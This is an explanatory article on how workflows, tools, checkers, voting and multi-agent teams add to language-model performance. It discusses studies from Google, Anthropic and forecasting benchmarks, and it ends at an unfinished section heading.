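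Large collections don't fit in a model's input. The fictional company's archive has 601 million tokens, about 600 times as many as a million-token input can hold. Reading even its smallest version, with 1.7 million tokens, would take about 300 times as many tokens per question as a single keyword search, although developers can reuse some of the calculation between questions. Longer inputs are more useful for giving the model 100 candidate passages instead of three, so that the search doesn't have to rank the right one at the very top.

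## What can a workflow add to a model that stays the same?

A workflow adds most when it supplies something the model lacks, such as a relevant document, an exact calculation or a reliable test of its answers. Some workflows only add compute, by asking the model the same question many times or having copies of it discuss the answer. This often helps, but a single model might use the extra compute just as well.

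Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues (2024), in *The shift from models to compound AI systems*, argued that workflows would probably remain the best way to get good results from AI. They saw "no clear end in sight" to model scaling, but thought improving the system around a model was often cheaper and faster than training a better one. In their example, a model solves 30% of coding contest problems, and tripling its training budget raises this to 35%. A system that samples many programs from the original model and tests each one might reach 80%.

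Those numbers are hypothetical, but Google's AlphaCode 2 worked this way. It generated up to a million programs for each problem, then filtered and scored them, and matched the 85th percentile of human contestants. Coding contests suit this approach unusually well because programs are easy to test.

The essay gives other reasons that have little to do with ability. A system can look up today's information, or answer using only the files a particular user is allowed to see. Developers can filter a model's outputs, which gives them more control than training alone. They can also choose how much to spend on each answer. Many people would pay a few dollars for a correct legal opinion, but suggestions that appear as a programmer types have to be cheap. FrugalGPT, a system that learns which models to send each question to, matched the quality of the best single service at up to 90% lower cost.

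Some of the essay's writers worked with Databricks, which sells software for building such systems. But their reasons would all still hold if models kept improving.

### Splitting a task and using tools

Splitting a job into steps gives each model call less to read and do. It also lets a developer inspect the result of each step and give some steps to ordinary programs, such as the date calculator in the dishwasher example.

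Splitting a long job into steps helps if it makes the steps easier or makes mistakes easier to catch, but splitting alone doesn't make the job reliable. If any mistake ruins the result and mistakes are independent, a model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes a 20-step job correctly only about 36% of the time (0.95^20).

Tools can eliminate some kinds of mistake. AlphaGeometry combines a language model with a symbolic engine, a program that derives facts by fixed rules of logic. The model adds something to the diagram, such as an extra point, and the engine derives what follows. If that isn't enough to prove the result, the model adds something else. The model can make many unhelpful additions without producing a false proof, because the engine makes only valid deductions. On a timed test, the system did about as well as silver or gold medalists at the International Mathematical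 Olympiad.

With more general tools, the model also has to choose the right one. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) points out that an agent can't succeed by searching the web for information that exists only in a company's Slack messages. Poor tool descriptions also misled agents. Anthropic had an agent try out a flawed tool dozens of times and rewrite the tool's description, and later agents using the same model then finished their tasks in 40% less time.

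### Checking and retrying

Now add a checker to the 20-step job. It catches 80% of wrong steps, never rejects a right one, and allows one retry, which succeeds 95% of the time. Each step then succeeds with probability:

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.988

The job now succeeds 0.988^20 = 79% of the time, more than twice as often as before. To match this without the checker, the model's error rate per step would have to fall from 5% to 1.2%. The workflow averages fewer than one retry per job, so most of the extra work is checking.

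The table shows how the result depends on the checker and on the retries.

| Checker | Retries | One step succeeds | All 20 steps succeed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | None | 95% | 36% |
| Catches 80% of errors | One, 95% successful | 98.8% | 79% |
| Catches 80% of errors | Unlimited, 95% successful | 99.0% | 81% |
| Catches every error | One, 95% successful | 99.75% | 95% |
| Catches 80% of errors | One, 50% successful | 97% | 54% |

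Unlimited retries add only about two percentage points, because the system never retries the errors that the checker misses. A better checker helps much more. The last row is probably closer to many real jobs, since a model often fails a step because the step is hard, and it may well fail again. False alarms also do harm. If the checker rejects 10% of correct steps and the retries replace them, the 79% falls to about 71%.

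The best checkers don't share the model's weaknesses. A program test can catch a bug even if the model rates its code as correct, while a second call to the same model may repeat the misunderstanding that caused the bug.

Research reports have no such test, so Anthropic used a language model to grade them on accuracy, citations, completeness and choice of sources. A single call to the model that gave both a score and a pass-or-fail grade agreed best with human judgements. But it was people who noticed that early agents preferred content written to rank well in search engines over better sources, such as academic papers. Anthropic then added guidance on sources to the agents' instructions.

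Agents that work for a long time also need a way to recover when a tool breaks. Anthropic saves its agents' progress regularly, so a failure late in a job doesn't force them to start again.

### Voting

When no checker is available, a system can ask the model the same question several times and choose the most common answer. This works if the model gives the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. If one wrong answer is more common than the right one, voting makes the system choose that wrong answer more consistently.

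A model might answer half of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly 80% of the time and the other half correctly 40% of the time.

| Votes per question | Correct on the 80% questions | Correct on the 40% questions | Correct overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 60% |
| 5 | 94% | 32% | 63% |
| 21 | 99.9% | 17% | 59% |
| 101 | nearly 100% | 2% | 51% |

Accuracy rises from 60% with one vote to 63% with five. With more votes, it falls towards 50% as the system gets nearly all of one half (the 80% questions) right and nearly all of the other half (the 40% questions) wrong. Two extra votes can change the result only if the majority was a single vote. Such close votes soon become rare on the 80% questions, so accuracy there levels off. They stay common for longer on the 40% questions, where extra votes lower accuracy.

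In *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions about physics, other sciences, common misconceptions and whether evidence supported a claim. When they combined the model's answers by vote, accuracy often rose and then fell as they increased the number of calls. When they also asked the model to filter its answers before the vote, accuracy on some tests fell first and then rose.

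Chen and colleagues called a question easy if a very large number of votes would give the right answer, and difficult if it would give a wrong one. According to their slides, 53% of the physics questions were easy and 47% were difficult. More calls improved accuracy on the easy questions but reduced it on the difficult ones. On one difficult claim, GPT-3.5 gave the right verdict 34% of the time and a particular wrong one 56% of the time, so a large vote would almost always choose the wrong one.

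For two-answer questions on which voting first helps and then hurts, Chen and colleagues derived the best number of votes:

K = 2 × log[(α / (1 − α)) × (2p₁ − 1) / (1 − 2p₂)] / log[p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁))]

Here α is the share of easy questions, p₁ is the chance that one call answers an easy question correctly, and p₂ is the same chance for a difficult question. For the example above, the formula gives 5.4, so five is the best odd number of votes. In the team's simulations, the formula always gave the best number. A developer could estimate p₁ and p₂ from a small set of questions with known answers.

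GPT-3.5 is very old, so the share of difficult questions in these tests is a poor guide to current models. The argument still holds for any model that makes consistent mistakes, but only on questions with a few possible answers, since two essays almost never match.

With a reliable checker, further attempts don't make the result worse. If a model writes a correct program on 40% of its attempts, a good test will find one within five attempts 92% of the time.

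### Google's comparison of agent teams

A developer can also divide a job among several agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- Independent agents work separately, and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote.
- In a centralised team, a coordinator assigns the work, checks it and combines the results.
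- In a decentralised team, the agents discuss the task in rounds until they agree.
- A hybrid team has a coordinator but also lets the agents send each other some messages.

The researchers, most of them at Google, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from small ones to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the systems had the same tools and instructions. The latest version of the study covers 260 combinations of model, architecture and benchmark.

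The table shows the single agents' average scores and the relative change with two kinds of team.

| Task | Single agent | Centralised team | Independent agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis (Finance-Agent) | 34.9% | +81% | +57% |
| Finding information on the web (BrowseComp-Plus) | 31.8% | about 0% | −35% |
| Office tasks (Workbench) | 62.9% | −1% | −11% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 56.8% | −50% | −70% |
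| Fixing software (SWE-bench Verified) | 52.2% | −3% | −15% |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench) | 34.4% | −19% | +2% |

The average change across all teams and tasks was −0.3%, but results varied widely by task. On financial analysis, the centralised team raised the score from 34.9% to 63.1%, and the decentralised and hybrid teams did nearly as well. Decentralised teams also gained 9% on web research and 6% on office tasks. On planning, every kind of team scored at least 39% lower than a single agent.

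The agents' traces explain much of this. An analyst's question about a merger has independent parts, so one agent can read news and regulations while another reads company filings and a third looks at the effect on operations. A single agent working through the same sources often searched too narrowly.

Making a diorite wall in Minecraft takes three actions: looking up the recipe, moving the stone into place and crafting the wall. One agent on the team handled the recipe, another the inventory and a third the crafting. But the lookup is a single action and every agent can already see the inventory, so the first two agents added almost nothing except messages. Each message also used part of the budget the team needed for the task.

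Messages add up quickly in a team of agents. A single agent took about seven turns per task, while a centralised team took about 28 and a hybrid team about 44. Kim and colleagues predict from a fitted curve that six agents would take about 69 turns and ten would take about 157. They conclude that, on a fixed budget, agents in teams of more than three or four have too little left for their own reasoning. That limit isn't firm, since teams using Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven agents. The teams in the study were far smaller than some that companies ran in 2026.

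*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that teams building web applications used the fewest tokens per agent when they had about eight agents. The total number of tokens kept rising as teams grew, so smaller teams still used fewer tokens overall.

#### How errors spread

In the study, independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 7.8 times for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised ones. Kim and Liu (2026) explain in Google's plain-language summary, *Towards a science of scaling agent systems*, that a coordinator can catch mistakes before they reach the final answer, while nobody checks the work of independent agents.

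The 17-fold figure for independent agents is an estimate, from the tokens in the agents' records, of how much extra work the coordination failures caused. It can't mean that they failed 17 times as many tasks, because single agents already failed between 37% and 68% of the tasks on each benchmark. Measured by failed tasks, the teams' error rates were about 1.1 to 1.3 times a single agent's. After the researchers accounted for other features of the teams, such as their efficiency, error amplification had no statistically significant effect of its own on scores.

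A coordinator still seems useful for preventing particular mistakes. In 16% to 25% of cases, single agents failed to use information they had already found, compared with 8% for centralised teams. Hybrid teams misread messages, disagreed about who should do what or lost track of the task's state in 12% of cases, while centralised teams did so in 2%.

#### The 45% threshold

Kim and colleagues estimate that extra agents stop helping once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of the tasks (*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration*, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026). On the software and command-line benchmarks, this threshold correctly predicted whether a team would help in 15 of 16 cases.

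We should expect something like this because a strong agent leaves fewer failures for a team to fix, while the team's messages add overhead however strong the agent is. Large relative gains are also impossible when the starting score is high. For example, an 81% gain on the office tasks would have meant a score of 114%.

The exact threshold is less reliable. Decentralised teams still improved on single agents that scored 63% on the office tasks, and adding a coordinator made results worse on the command-line tasks, where single agents scored only 34%. The study calls the threshold its most robust finding, but the effect behind it, that extra agents help less when a single agent is strong, was not statistically significant. The effect that survived the study's strictest statistical tests is that teams also do better on tasks where a single agent does well.

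The formula for choosing a team may be more useful than the threshold. It picked the best architecture for 87% of the combinations the researchers held back, though it explained only 37% of the variation in scores. They tested only 20 tasks per combination on the software and command-line benchmarks, so individual results there could be wrong by about 20 percentage points.

### Anthropic's research system

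We would expect a team to do well at research, and Anthropic built its Research feature around a team of agents. A lead agent plans the work and starts several subagents, which search in parallel and return what they find. The lead agent then decides whether it needs more searches. At the end, another agent matches the claims in the report to their sources.

On Anthropic's internal research test, a Claude Opus 4 agent leading a team of Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. One task was to identify all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent ran its searches one at a time and failed.

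Google's results suggest that Anthropic might have done better to use its stronger model for the workers instead of the coordinator. Kim and colleagues found that, in web research by teams of mixed ability, strong workers with a weaker coordinator did better than the reverse for all three companies' models. This is only a hint, because Google and Anthropic used different tasks and models.

Delegation took a lot of work to get right. Early versions started 50 subagents for simple questions or searched endlessly for sources that didn't exist. When the lead agent's only instruction was to research the semiconductor shortage, one subagent looked into the 2021 crisis in the car industry and two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic now has the lead agent give each subagent a goal, an output format, suggested tools and clear limits. It also tells the lead agent to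 match effort to the task, using one agent and three to ten tool calls for a simple fact and more than ten subagents for complex research.

The team also uses far more compute. Anthropic's single agents typically use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many, or nearly four times as many as a single agent. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Anthropic says multi-agent systems work mainly because they help use enough tokens on the problem.

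This makes the 90.2% hard to interpret. A single agent that kept searching until it had used the same number of tokens might have done much better, although it would eventually have run out of room in its input. Subagents avoid that limit because each has its own input and returns only the relevant findings. Anthropic also found that moving from Claude Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 improved performance more than doubling the older model's token budget did. So even in a task that suits extra compute, a better model could help more than additional tokens.

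In 2025, Anthropic considered most programming a poor fit for teams of agents, because its parts depend on each other and agents were not yet good at coordinating as they worked.

### Do the gains survive at equal compute?

Many published comparisons give the workflow far more compute than the model alone. When Google launched Gemini, it reported a score of 90.0% on MMLU, ahead of GPT-4's 86.4%. But Gemini had answered each question 32 times and GPT-4 only once. With one answer per question, Gemini scored 83.7%, behind GPT-4.

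*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares single agents with five kinds of team, all with the same limit on thinking tokens, which a model uses to reason before its final answer. The test questions require several linked facts, such as a film's director, then the director's birthplace, then that town's population. The table shows average accuracy across four models and two sets of questions. In the sequential team, a planner splits the question into steps and agents solve them in order.

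| Thinking tokens allowed | Single agent | Sequential team | Debate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

Teams did better only with the smallest budget, 100 tokens, which is too small for either approach to reason properly. That advantage may also be partly an artefact, because the Gemini models didn't keep closely to the requested budgets. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent led debate by three percentage points, and with 10,000 the two were nearly equal.

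Tran and Kiela explain the result with a theorem from information theory. Let C be everything the single agent can read, M the messages that the agents in a team pass on, and Y the right answer. Since the agents write M from C, the messages can't contain more information about the answer:

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

I is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If a team passes on a summary of a document, it may leave out the sentence that matters, but it can't add a fact the document doesn't contain.

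The theorem assumes a perfect reader, but real models often misuse long or confusing inputs. To test this, the researchers corrupted the text given to one model. When they replaced 30% of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still did better than the sequential team. At 70%, the sequential team did clearly better, possibly because its separate steps helped it filter out the random tokens. The single agent stayed ahead when the researchers instead added irrelevant sentences on similar topics, which is closer to what happens in search results.

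Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, examined nine published studies that compared teams with single models. In 123 comparisons, a team beat a single answer and the study also tested repeated sampling without communication. The team's advantage disappeared against repeated sampling in 53 of those comparisons. On average, teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower than sampling or single agents on a matched budget.

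In one of the nine studies, a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, and a debate among five agents raised this to 71.5%. But a simple vote on the five agents' first answers, before any discussion, was right 74.7% of the time. The debate appeared to help because it started with five answers, and the discussion then undid part of the gain.

In a new experiment with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies debate difficult exam questions for three rounds. This took 15 calls but used as many tokens as 22 separate answers, because the copies also read each other's messages. The debate scored 56.7%, while a vote among 16 separate answers scored 58.1% with fewer tokens, though that difference could be due to chance. The debate did more clearly worse on unanimous errors, with all five copies agreeing on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for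 five separate answers.

Discussion can make good agents worse even if it corrects more of their mistakes than it causes on any given answer. Suppose that in each round, a wrong agent switches to the right answer with probability a, and a right agent switches to a wrong one with probability b. If a share p of the agents is right now, the expected share after the next round is:

p + (1 − p) × a − p × b

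Over many rounds, the share of agents with the right answer moves towards a / (a + b), where a is the chance that a wrong agent switches to the right answer and b is the chance that a right agent switches to a wrong one. If a is 30% and b is 10%, the limit is 75%. Agents that start at 50% improve, but agents that start at 80% get worse because they have more right answers to lose. This calculation ignores how many other agents disagree, which real agents probably pay attention to. A checker is valuable because blocking changes from right answers to wrong ones would bring b close to zero and the limit close to 100%.

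The 4.2-point deficit may not be the usual effect of using a team. Six of the nine studies were designed as sceptical tests of the claims for teams, and the nine include Tran and Kiela's results. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi used only the software and command-line tasks from Google's study, leaving out the financial analysis where teams gained most.

Google also matched the budgets only roughly. It capped the total number of steps, but a single agent achieved about three times as many successes per token as a centralised team, so the teams probably used more tokens. Matching tokens exactly might have reduced the teams' gains, but it seems unlikely to have removed an 81% gain entirely, especially as Google gave the single agent extra steps to make up for working alone.

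The main difference is what the agents know. In a debate about an exam question, the agents all read the same text, so their messages contain no new evidence, while in financial research each agent can find documents that the others haven't seen. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi likewise expects communication to help most when agents have different evidence, when an outside checker can test their answers, or when different models make different mistakes.

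Even then, giving all the evidence to one agent works better if it fits in the context window. In another of his tests, five agents each had some of the clues needed to choose among four candidates. After debating, they chose the right one only 18% of the time, below the 25% expected from guessing. A single call to the same small model with all the clues was right 92.5% of the time.

A team of agents can also be worth using for its speed alone. At Anthropic, running subagents and tool calls in parallel cut the time for complex research by up to 90%. A customer who needs the answer in minutes may pay more for the same accuracy.

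## What did scale, retrieval and workflow each add in forecasting events?

Predicting real events is one of the few tasks on which researchers have separately measured the effects of better models, news search and other workflow steps. In the most detailed test, the better model accounted for roughly 40% of the improvement, search for about a third, and the remaining steps for about a quarter, though these shares depend heavily on the questions.

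Forecasting suits this comparison because a model can't have memorised the answer to a question such as whether a government will fall next month. Its training data also lacks the most recent events, so we would expect news search to help.

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average of (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it doesn't. If it rains on 80% of such days, the forecaster averages 0.16. Always saying 100% would average 0.20 and always saying 50% would average 0.25, so honest probabilities get the best score. Nobody can beat 0.16 on those days without more information, so a score well above zero may still be close to the best possible. Scores on different sets of questions aren't directly comparable,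 because some events are harder to predict.

### A workflow from 2024

In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) first asked 14 models to forecast without any news. Most did about as well as always guessing 50%. The best, a version of GPT-4, scored 0.208. The crowd (the combined forecast of people on five forecasting platforms) scored 0.149.

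The team then built a workflow around GPT-4. A model splits the question into sub-questions and writes search queries, and the system fetches news articles published before the forecast date. A cheaper model discards irrelevant articles and summarises the rest. The forecasting model reads the 15 most relevant summaries, writes arguments for and against the event, weighs them, checks its forecast for overconfidence and gives a probability. The system collects six forecasts, drops the extremes and averages the rest. Three of the six come from ordinary GPT-4 and three from a version fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of reasoning that had produced more accurate forecasts than the crowd's on older questions.

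The full system scored 0.179 on 914 questions (lower is better), about halfway between plain GPT-4 and the crowd. It scored 0.186 without fine-tuning and 0.206 without fine-tuning or search. Search therefore accounted for about 0.020 of the 0.029 improvement over plain GPT-4 and fine-tuning for 0.007, while better instructions added almost nothing.

Search and fine-tuning could also make up for a weaker model. A version that forecast with only fine-tuned GPT-3.5 scored 0.183, much better than GPT-4 without news, though it was trained on reasoning written by GPT-4 and Claude 2.1. The full system did worst relative to the crowd when the crowd was nearly certain, because it rarely gave very low probabilities.

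### ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Chen and colleagues, 2024) is a regularly updated set of 1,000 questions whose answers are unknown when forecasters submit their predictions. Half of each round's questions now come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and mostly concern one-off events. Software generates the other half from databases of economic statistics, share prices, armed conflicts and similar records. For the human comparison, 39 superforecasters answered once, in July 2024.

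The best models improved steadily after that. The Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* reports difficulty-adjusted scores, where lower is better, of 0.117 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, and 0.102 for xAI's Grok 4.20 a year later. Superforecasters still led by 0.017, a gap that would take about another year to close at that rate.

A straight line fitted to these scores reaches parity in November 2026. *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) estimated parity in March 2027 from the Brier scores and in May 2027 from a rescaled version of them. All three estimates had uncertainty ranges of nearly two years or more.

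Parity seems to have come sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems, including ones from xAI and Google DeepMind, were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, has a similar structure to the 2024 workflow, but it uses several models and has another model analyse their reasoning before the final forecast. It ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, a first for AI. Three months earlier, the best AI's error on those questions had been about 50% larger than the superforecasters', according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026).

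Good Judgment, which sells superforecasting services, fairly objected in *Not So Fast* that ForecastBench was comparing improving machines with a human result from 2024. The Forecasting Research Institute also says its statistical adjustment becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. The institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

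These standings can't separate the effect of better models from that of better workflows, because the leaderboard allows search, fine-tuning and combinations of models.

### The AIA Forecaster, part by part

In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) tested the parts of a workflow separately. Their system, built at the investment firm Bridgewater, runs ten agents that each choose their own news searches and produce a forecast. A supervisor agent looks for disagreements and runs further searches to resolve them. If it is highly confident in its revised forecast, that forecast replaces the average of the ten. A statistical correction then makes the result more extreme.

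On 498 questions from ForecastBench, the best language-model entry from 2024 scored 0.133, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.122, superforecasters scored 0.111 and the full AIA system scored 0.108. The difference between the superforecasters and the AIA system could be due to chance. The table shows what each part contributed on the same questions.

| Part | Score without it | Score with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
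| Agents that search repeatedly | 0.123 | 0.114 |
| Average of ten forecasts instead of one | 0.118 | 0.114 |
| Supervisor that can search | 0.114 | 0.113 |
| Statistical correction | 0.114 | 0.108 |

Search quality mattered a lot. When the system ran a few queries at the start and the model couldn't follow them up, the score was 0.117 with the better of two search services and 0.122 with the other, hardly an improvement on no search. Poor search may explain why Karger and colleagues found no benefit from searching.

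The supervisor helped only when it could look things up. A supervisor that only read the ten forecasts and then wrote its own scored 0.117, worse than the simple average, because it gave too much weight to outliers. Similarly, agents in the debates gained little from talking when they had all read the same text.

The correction counteracts the models' habit of hedging towards 50%. It multiplies the logarithm of the odds by √3:

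log(q / (1 − q)) = √3 × log(p / (1 − p))

Here p is the system's forecast and q is the corrected one. A forecast of 70% becomes 81%, 95% becomes 99.4%, and 50% stays the same. The correction takes almost no compute and helped more than averaging or the supervisor. Correcting the simple average gave a score of 0.108, the same as the full system, so the supervisor may add little after the correction. A similar correction also improves the superforecasters' scores, but the AIA system still did slightly better than the corrected human forecasts.

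### Leaked answers and market prices

Alur and colleagues ran these tests on events that had already happened, so the search could reveal the answers. For example, an agent forecasting whether Alphabet's shares would reach $190 by December 2024 might search for an analysis of the stock and find an article saying they had. Date filters can't fully prevent this, because websites update old articles and publication dates can be wrong.

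The team estimated that 1.65% of search results contained information from after the forecast date. In a deliberately harsh check, they set every forecast that showed repeated signs of leakage to 50%, and the score rose only from 0.1159 to 0.1166. Leaks therefore don't seem to explain the result.

The choice of forecast dates can also leak information. If a question asks whether something will happen by June and it happens in March, the question closes early. A researcher who spaces the forecast dates between the question's opening and its actual closing uses the outcome to choose them. Halawi and colleagues avoided this by using the planned closing date.

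Access to market prices makes scores harder to interpret. A prediction market's price reflects traders' estimate of an event's probability, and ForecastBench gives forecasters this price on its market questions. Alur and colleagues tested the effect on 76 such questions.

| | No search | Agents that search |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No market price | 0.116 | 0.085 |
| Market price shown | 0.103 | 0.075 |

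The price alone scored 0.096, so the model without search would have scored better by copying it. Search improved the score by 0.031 without the price and by 0.028 with it, so showing the model the price hid very little of the benefit of search here, although Alur and colleagues argue that it hides much of it.

Many other systems would also have scored better by copying the market price. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) found that 442 of 527 ForecastBench entries scored significantly worse on market questions than the price they had seen. After correcting for the number of tests, no entry was reliably better than the price. Cassi's system and the superforecasters, who also saw the price, came closest. Without the price, ForecastBench's own baseline models did barely better than always answering 50%. A good score on these questions may therefore be weak evidence that a model can forecast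 on its own.

Prices are also harder to beat on busy markets. On 1,610 questions from such markets, the AIA system scored 0.126 and the market price scored 0.111. A weighted average of the two, about one-third AIA and two-thirds price, scored 0.106, so the system had some information that the traders had missed.

### Tournaments on live questions

A tournament on events that haven't happened yet removes the risk of leaked answers. The forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) runs tournaments for developers' bots and compares the ten best bots with ten of its professional forecasters. The bots can't see the professionals' forecasts.

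For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus takes each team's median forecast and calculates 100 × ln(bots' probability / professionals' probability), using the probability each team gave to the actual outcome. If an event happens after the bots said 60% and the professionals 75%, the bots score −22. Zero means the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score |
| --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
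| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The bot team and the professional team were statistically indistinguishable in both 2026 seasons. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots to the team didn't help. All 274 together scored −12.08, presumably because the weaker bots made the combined forecast less accurate.

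AI did even better in the Metaculus Cup, a separate contest with hundreds of entrants. An AI won it for the first time on 5 September 2026, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

To compare models, Metaculus also entered 65 of its own bots in the spring tournament. All used the same 30-line prompt, and most searched the news and then averaged five forecasts. Metaculus ran eight models at both standard and higher reasoning effort, and all eight scored better at higher effort. GPT-5.1's average score against the other Metaculus bots, for example, rose from 4.6 to 11.3. Changing the search service made no clear difference.

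More elaborate bots have overtaken these simple ones. The best simple bot came 2nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025, 14th of 134 that autumn and 18th of 173 in spring 2026. Metaculus concludes that models have become much better at using harnesses. That may be true, but 14th and 18th were both just outside the top tenth, so the only real drop was in 2025. Some of the elaborate bots' advantage could also have come from better models, because developers could switch to newer ones during the season while Metaculus kept its own bots the same. Its best bot used GPT-5.1, but nine of the ten highest-placed developers who answered its survey used GPT-5.4.

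### Dividing the gain

The AIA tests roughly separate the gain from a newer model from the gain from the workflow. The full AIA system improved on the score of the best language-model entry of 2024 by 0.025 on the same 498 questions. Moving from the 2024 entry to o3 contributed 0.011 of this, or about 43%, and the workflow contributed the other 0.014. Search and the statistical correction can explain nearly all of the workflow's gain, with search adding about one and a half times as much as the correction. Averaging also helped, but these tests don't show how much of its benefit overlaps with that of search and the correction.

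The 43% came from a better model, but not necessarily from scale. o3 has almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o, so reinforcement learning and longer reasoning probably matter more here than a bigger pretraining run. Higher reasoning effort also improved the Metaculus bots without a change of model.

Search can be worth far more than a third when the answer depends on recent news. In August 2025, Alur and colleagues ran their system on live markets without showing it the prices. On the 64 markets that closed within days, it scored 0.100 with search and 0.361 without, which is much worse than always saying 50%. The sample is small. A larger model with the same training data would have missed the same news without search.

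The workflow's contribution can also be expressed as a lead in time over ordinary models. The AIA system's advantage over o3 equalled about a year of progress on ForecastBench. In February 2026 Metaculus projected that models with its standard prompt would pass the professionals by mid-2027, about a year after the bot team had nearly caught up with them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (November 2026) puts ordinary models only about six months behind the specialised systems.

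## Do stronger models make workflows unnecessary?

Stronger models make some parts of a workflow unnecessary, mostly those that tell the model how to think. They make better use of some other parts, and a few parts supply things no model can supply for itself.

People usually hold one of three views on this question. Some see workflows as a substitute for scale, because a cheap model in a good harness (the software that gives it tools, memory and instructions) can match an expensive one. Others think workflows multiply the benefits of scale, because a better model gets more out of the same tools. A third group sees workflows as temporary aids that developers can drop once the next model performs well without them.

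### How much training is a workflow worth?

Suppose a calculator raises a model's score on a maths test from 50% to 60%. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) compares such improvements with bigger training runs using the compute-equivalent gain, which is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to give the same score without the technique. If a model trained with five times the compute would also score 60% without the calculator, the gain is 5.

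One example is Toolformer, a model with 6.7 billion parameters that its developers fine-tuned to use tools such as a calculator, a search engine and a calendar. On tests of facts, maths and dates it beat GPT-3, which took about 20 times as much compute to train. The fine-tuning therefore helped on those tests more than a 20-fold increase in training compute would have, and it took only about 0.1% of the original training compute.

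| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Compute per answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Toolformer's tools | above 20 on some tests | unchanged |
| Retrieving similar text while predicting | above 43 on one dataset, lower on others | up to 1.1 times |
| Prompting for step-by-step reasoning | above 9 on many tests | 10 times |
| LATS, an agent that searches for solutions | above 10 on a programming test | about 80 times |
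| Rating 100 solutions and choosing the best | above 26 on a maths test | 200 times |

Most of the techniques Davidson and colleagues surveyed had a gain above 5, and some were above 20. They took these results from other researchers' papers and have little confidence in any single figure. Their survey also includes fine-tuning on better data, which isn't a workflow. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) adds that a method's gain can depend on the amount of compute at which it's measured, so a figure from a small model may not hold for a large one. A gain of 20 on one test also doesn't make a technique as useful as 20 times the training, because more pretraining helps with nearly everything, while a tool such as a calculator helps with arithmetic.

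Epoch AI's newer *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* fitted a curve relating pretraining compute to test scores, then used it to estimate how much compute GPT-4o would have needed to match o1. On difficult science questions, the estimate was about nine times as much. Across several pairs of models and tests, the central estimate was about 10 times, with a range from 1 to 100.

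Gundlach, Brown and colleagues used public results for 18 models to measure how much it costs to reach a given accuracy. In the best cases, switching harnesses made the same accuracy about 100 times cheaper. They estimate that better algorithms cut prices about tenfold a year, so this saving would equal roughly two years of progress. But their baseline was a single general-purpose harness, and most of the alternatives were designed for the test, so part of the saving probably comes from a poor baseline.

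Whether a workflow is cheaper than more training also depends on how many questions it answers. *AI System-to-Model Innovation* (Schiestle and Imbrie, 2025), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, repeats a suggestion by Noam Brown of OpenAI that spending 15 cents on an answer instead of 1 cent could replace an increase in training costs from $1 billion to $10 billion. The extra 14 cents per answer would equal the extra $9 billion in training costs after about 64 billion answers. A company that answers a billion questions a day would reach that number in about two months, but a research group with a few thousand hard questions would never reach it.

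### A cheap model with more calls

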